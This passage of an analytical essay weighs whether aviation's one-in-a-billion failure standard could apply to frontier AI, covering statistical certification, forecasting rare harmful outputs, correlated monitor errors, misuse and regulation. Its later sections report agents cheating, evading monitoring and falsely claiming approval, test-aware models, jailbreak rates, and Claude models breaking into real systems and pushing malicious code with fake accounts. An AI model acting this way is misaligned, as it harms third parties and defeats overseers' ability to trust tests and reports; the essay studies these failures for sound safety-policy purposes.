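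The arithmetic is much like a fault tree's, but the inputs are weaker. An engineer can look up how often similar pumps have failed, and even then the FAA allows a factor of three for error. If a regulator set a ceiling between the human and simulated estimates of ransomware risk, whether a model passed would depend on which estimate was used.

Cybercrime risk is also easier to estimate than most, because experts have decades of incidents to draw on, even though attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often hide breaches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same multiplication to biological attacks, for which there is little historical data and most of the scenarios tested are hypothetical. There is no relevant record for loss of control over an AI system.

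*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that methods from nuclear power and aerospace are of limited use for frontier AI. Those methods assume that people can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose models work in open-ended settings. The workshop also left open how to validate a risk model. As a partial solution, the paper describes reporting a range of risk, with its assumptions stated, instead of a single probability.

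Experts surveyed about a broad range of AI risks give probabilities far above anything aviation would accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of these each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophe was defined broadly, to include $100 billion in losses as well as a million deaths, and the list of risks included inequality and environmental harm. These are opinions about society as a whole, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether one company's model complies. Still, they make it hard to assume that the risk is already close to one in a billion.

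### Certifying a model by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose testing the system itself. A regulator would first publicly set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input variations the system must handle. The developer would then show by sampling that the system stays within the limit. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical work of showing compliance. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

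For an image classifier, the test starts with a picture that the network labels correctly. The tester makes many small random changes to it, such as added glare, and each time records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, the tester calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

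The tester can use the normal curve to estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, but a sample of 1,000 seldom includes anything beyond four. Beyond the sampled range, the estimate depends on an assumption about the curve's shape. Suppose one change in 10,000 confuses the network completely. A sample of 1,000 would miss all such changes about 90 percent of the time, and the scores it did include could fit a normal curve perfectly. The calculation might then give 10⁻⁹ when the true failure rate was 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness in this way.

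For small networks, where an exact calculation is possible, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the true probabilities. Language models are harder to assess. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, which invalidates the method's formal guarantee. The estimates were still within about 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. An error of that size is small for a system that fails about 5 or 6 percent of the time, but it is 1.7 million times as large as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹.

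The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give it for 10⁻⁹. The formula Pai used for the taxiway sign detector gives, for 99 percent confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹:

ln(2 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ pictures

At a million pictures a second, that would take more than 80,000 years. The formula is very cautious, but even in the best case, where no trial fails, the test would need about 4.6 billion independent trials.

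Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with automatic car brakes, as a proof of concept rather than a certification of a real system. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour but compare it with the probability of an error per altered picture. At ten pictures a second, a system with an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per picture would make an error about every 28,000 hours, if errors were independent.

The certificate covers only random variations within the agreed range, so it excludes deliberate attacks. It also requires a known right answer for each input. That suits a pedestrian detector much better than a general-purpose model that writes software and gives medical advice.

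### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to millions of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behavior found in tests is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the behaviors that such tests miss.

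A language model can answer the same query differently each time, and their method relies on this. A request for a poison recipe might fail 9,999 times and work once. They call the chance that it works the query's elicitation probability. Measuring this for every test query shows how close the model comes to giving a harmful answer, even if it never gives one during the test.

They then look only at the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way. For example, if it is 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. The method assumes that the exponent will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

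| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | About 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | About 1.7% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among a million queries, at least one would produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 times it was asked.

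Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on its Claude models. They used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of these tests, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

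This is useful for deciding which problems to fix before release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for enforcing a limit. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 test queries to even one billion is a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would be prohibitively expensive.

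The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Users may find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it will try another approach when one fails. A forecast of harmful answers also does not estimate how many of them would lead to harm.

### One in a billion of what?

The FAA's limit applies to each flight hour, which suits airliners because an hour of flight exposes one planeload of people to much the same danger each time. AI has no such obvious unit. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day from 100 million users, and each query takes a minute. The same limit of 10⁻⁹ would then allow very different numbers of failures:

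| Limit of 10⁻⁹ for each | Amount in a year | Failures expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 365 billion | 365 |
| Hour of use | 6.1 billion | 6 |
| User per year | 100 million | 0.1 |
| Model per year | 1 | 0.000000001 |

With a limit per query, the model would fail about once a day. That rate would be acceptable if each failure were a rude reply, but not if it were a usable recipe for a biological weapon.

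For catastrophes, a limit per year makes more sense than one per query, because the victims may never have used the model. It also matters whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. Ten models, each at its limit, would together pose roughly ten times the risk of one, just as an airliner's total allowance grows with its number of catastrophic failure conditions. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a limit on harm within 12 months could miss that risk.

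The large number of queries makes a low failure rate quicker to demonstrate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an aircraft system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. A model that answers a billion queries a day reaches three billion in three days. If none of them failed, and the queries were independent, this would show with the same confidence that the model's failure rate was below 10⁻⁹ per query. A new version could build up a similar record within days of its release.

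To use that record, the developer would have to notice every failure. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, and the one real failure would be hidden among them. Some failures, such as a subtle error in a computer program, might go unnoticed for months.

This kind of measurement also works only for harms that society can tolerate long enough to count. It could establish how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but not the probability that it causes a one-time disaster. A year without a catastrophe is only one year of evidence, however many queries the model answered. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions, to show that the annual probability was below 1 in 1,000.

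### Rates that people have measured

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

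Even the lowest rate is eight million times 10⁻⁹, but that ratio doesn't measure how far AI is from aviation's standard, because the rates count different things. Deleting a colleague's file isn't a catastrophe, the scenarios give agents a chance to cheat that ordinary work might not, and the AI rates are per test run rather than per hour of use. They are better compared with the failure rate of one elevator channel on the invented airliner, which is only one factor in the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured the other factors for a cheating agent, which are how often it would have access to something dangerous and how often people or other software would fail to stop it.

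Gray Swan also measures how often its attacks get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4 percent per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But if attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76 percent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once.

Data from real use avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

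Such figures count only what the researchers detected. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating in agent tests may miss cases and are not absolute claims about any model's behavior. Other collections give no rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, but not how many tasks agents completed without such an incident.

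A regulator could still set a ceiling on a measured rate, such as the share of real sessions in which an agent evades monitoring. Aviation authorities limit altimeter errors in a similar way, but they have a model that links those errors to collisions. No comparable model links an agent's false report about a programming task to a catastrophe. A ceiling on such reports would therefore limit a known kind of misbehavior without establishing how much risk remained.

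## What else would an AI version of the rule lack?

An AI version of the rule would lack most of the other things that make aviation's number believable. A manufacturer that calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ also has a known list of functions, independent backups, tests that resemble flight and decades of experience with similar designs, and answers to an authority that can ground the fleet. Frontier AI has weak versions of some of these. New laws could create an investigator or a power to block a release, but they couldn't make models fail independently or behave the same way in tests as in real use.

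### A list of functions

An airliner's safety assessment starts from a list of the airplane's functions. Engineers can complete the list because parts such as the elevators do one job. Section 25.1309 covers only approved operating conditions, so engineers don't have to consider every way somebody might use the airplane.

A general-purpose model has no such list. The same model can plan a school timetable and run a company's servers. What it can do depends partly on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it, so a customer can introduce a new kind of failure after the developer has finished assessing the model. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organizations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

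The best reply is to start from the harms instead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The approach is sound, since a fault tree also starts from the bad outcome, and four harms are far easier to manage than every possible use. The difficulty is in tracing each harm to its possible causes. Engineers can get from "loss of elevators" to particular pumps because they know what the elevators depend on, but nobody has a comparable diagram of how a model might contribute to a biological attack.

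Regulators could also approve particular uses rather than whole models. That would help with a system that only reads X-rays in a hospital, because it has a list of functions. A general assistant would still have no list, and it is much more useful to somebody planning an attack.

### Safeguards that fail separately

AI developers also use several layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this kind of monitoring as typical. As with the elevator channels, if even a small share of failures affect both layers, they can cancel most of the benefit of the second.

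Nobody has measured that share for catastrophic failures, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of models on how sentences relate in meaning, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for questions that every model gets wrong.

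| Study | Models | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first question set | 71 | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, second question set | 349 | The same, 42% of the time | 13% at random |
| Kohli | 9, from 7 families | All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items | Fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
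| Chen | 67, from 21 providers | All were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems | 2.3%, predicted from the correlations between pairs |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as one would expect. But more accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is awkward for a developer, who would want the best available model as a monitor.

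Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

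Chen proves that even the correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails together. An assessor who checked backups two at a time could therefore underestimate the chance of losing all of them. The measured excess is less certain, because it comes from only 17 problems. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure for all 67 models, so some of the shared failures may not be real.

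Voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

These experiments concern facts and language, not dangerous actions. A monitor may only have to notice that something looks wrong, which could be easier than answering a law question. Developers can also choose models that tend to fail on different questions. Chen found that a diverse group of models did better than one model of similar quality answering repeatedly.

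A better option is a different kind of safeguard, such as a computer with no outside connection, which doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. But a human mistake can still defeat it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that all came from the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In aviation this would be a common-cause failure, because the same error removed the barrier and made the instructions false, which gave the model a reason to treat real targets as simulated.

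### Deliberate misuse

The FAA's guidance counts bird strikes and cabin fires as external events that a safety assessment must consider, but it excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Aviation deals with attackers through separate security rules and standards.

This is sensible, because the arithmetic doesn't hold when someone causes failures deliberately. Two independent failures that each occur on 1 in 1,000 flights will coincide on about one flight in a million, but a saboteur can cause both on the same flight. Someone attacking an AI model can likewise try many approaches, keep the ones that work and combine them.

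An AI limit that copied the exclusion would omit misuse, one of the main risks. Developers have safeguards against it, but testers from the AI Security Institute got around them in every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The same page has the best evidence that safeguards can improve. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

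A regulator could require a testable minimum time of this kind. But hours of effort aren't a probability of harm, because a determined group can spend weeks on the problem, and once someone publishes a working method, others can use it almost immediately.

An AI rule could also follow aviation in treating accidents and misuse separately, with a limit on accident risk and prescribed safeguards against misuse. Airlines, for example, lock cockpit doors without calculating the probability of a hijacking. The public would then need to know that the limit covered only accidents, since misuse may be the larger part of the risk from AI.

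### Tests the system can recognize

A language model may recognize that it is in a test and act differently as a result, whereas a pump works no better when an engineer is watching it. Boeing's battery test was also misleading, but because the ground wire was missing, and later investigators could correct that by adding one.

In 96 percent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this without behaving differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behavior, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to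 36 percent for three earlier models. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations also disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in a cybersecurity test because training improved them or because they recognized the evaluation. Either could produce the same test scores, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

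*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad behavior in a test is still important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When the researchers recreated the test, Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So its belief that it was in a test doesn't fully excuse what it did.

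This is a good reason to act on failed tests. But certification depends on passed tests, and test awareness makes those doubtful. Monitoring real use would help, although a developer gets that evidence only after release, and it may become harder to get. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

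### Stable designs and service experience

The FAA calls a system "conventional" if its functions, technology and intended use are all closely similar to those of approved systems in common use. According to Downer, most of an airliner's record comes from designs that change slowly enough to remain this similar. Frontier AI models change within months. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos 5.2.

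Developers would also find it hard to tell which parts of an old model's record apply to the new one. Boeing's engineers could compare each component of the 727 with its counterpart on the 707. Retraining a model changes its weights throughout, so the developer has no list of parts that stayed the same.

A popular model builds up a large record within days, which can be used to defend fast replacement, but that record leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, after AISI had tested Mythos 5, so a model's record may not be complete until its successor is in use.

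Slower development would reduce the problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give testers time to find obvious problems, but the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

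### Withdrawing a dangerous model

When the FAA grounds an airliner, it knows who owns each aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can act even faster by switching the model off for everyone at once or going back to an older version.

Nobody can do this with a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can download them, copy them and run the model in private. A government could forbid its use, and most businesses would probably comply, but officials couldn't find every copy. Theft creates the same problem for unpublished models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that model weights are valuable targets, including for well-resourced governments.

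*Certified Safe* describes an early American drug recall. In 1937 a company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained an ingredient of antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, but by the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died. The recall was possible because each bottle was in one place, whereas an AI model's files can be copied at almost no cost.

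Regulators could treat publishing a model's weights as irreversible and demand stronger evidence beforehand. They might require the developer to first offer the model only through its own servers for some months, while it could still be withdrawn. That would catch some problems, but other people can retrain published weights to remove the safeguards, and the record from those months wouldn't cover the altered version.

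### Certifiers and investigators

The FAA can refuse to certify an airplane, and an independent agency, the NTSB, investigates if it crashes. AI has the beginnings of both functions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent tests of leading systems before and after release. But the institute is a research organization that works with developers to strengthen safeguards, and developers don't need a certificate from it.

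The July 2026 incident shows what an investigation of an AI failure can look like. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

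AISI published an incident report in August, and both organizations published analyses of the model's behavior on October 23. AISI could run the model repeatedly in simulated versions of the test. That was one advantage over crash investigators, who can't put the same crew back in the same airplane.

They were less independent, however. AISI was investigating a failure in its own test, and Anthropic was investigating its own model. In the case of the four break-ins, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It found them while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluation group. This is a fair argument for having outside investigators. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

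Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which warns that AI systems may become harder to audit beforehand and to investigate afterwards.

Anthropic has proposed much stronger powers. Its June framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let an outside evaluator stop a release. Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: required risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company with nearly as much access as an employee, a limit on how fast AI may build better AI, and control over the general pace of progress. The government could also block risky training.

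Power over training matters more for AI than it would for aviation because an AI company can use an unreleased model internally, while an airline can't quietly carry passengers in an uncertified airplane. *Certified Safe* lists such unapproved use among the five main obstacles to licensing. Evaluators inside the company might notice such use.

A regulator with the power to block a model also needs a good standard for deciding when to use it. The FAA has a written rule and an accepted method for showing compliance. Without agreement on what evidence an AI model needs for approval, officials would have to decide each case by judgment, with a powerful company pressing them to approve. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including defined thresholds and organizations able to assess models, "has yet to be built". Anthropic's plan also needs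 those thresholds and organizations.

Critics attack Amodei's ideas from opposite directions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection is weaker against the November plan, which gives the decisive powers to government, although a leading company would still have drafted the outline of its own regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. AI has no accident record like aviation's to support that claim, so Mowshowitz is right to ask for an argument.

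Politics may matter more than either objection. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. US legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but the White House may still resist.

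### Safety cases instead of fixed methods

If regulators don't know which methods work, they can ask the developer to argue that its system is safe. Anthropic's June framework comes close to requiring such an argument, known as a safety case. Developers would publish regular reports on their overall risk, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's reports and tests.

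The flexibility is valuable because a fixed list of tests could be out of date within months, but a safety case still needs evidence. A developer can argue that its model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model wouldn't try. The first argument weakens as the model improves. The second depends on safeguards that fail independently of one another, and the third depends on the model behaving as well outside tests as it does in them.

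Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 isn't a formal safety case, but it shows how this can go wrong. The company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low, based partly on the audits described above. The estimate that cheema found missing would have connected those audits to behavior in real use. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its figure on test awareness, without which outsiders couldn't have seen the gap. But the developer decided what the argument had to include. Under a fixed rule, the regulator could have required an estimate of the effect before accepting the audits as evidence.

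*Certified Safe* proposes combining the two approaches. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would write a list of specific requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the regulator would check the results. This resembles the special conditions that the FAA wrote for the 787's batteries, and it lets the rules change with the technology without leaving the developer to choose what it must prove. But a good requirement doesn't help if the planned experiments overlook the danger, as the 787's missing short-circuit test showed.
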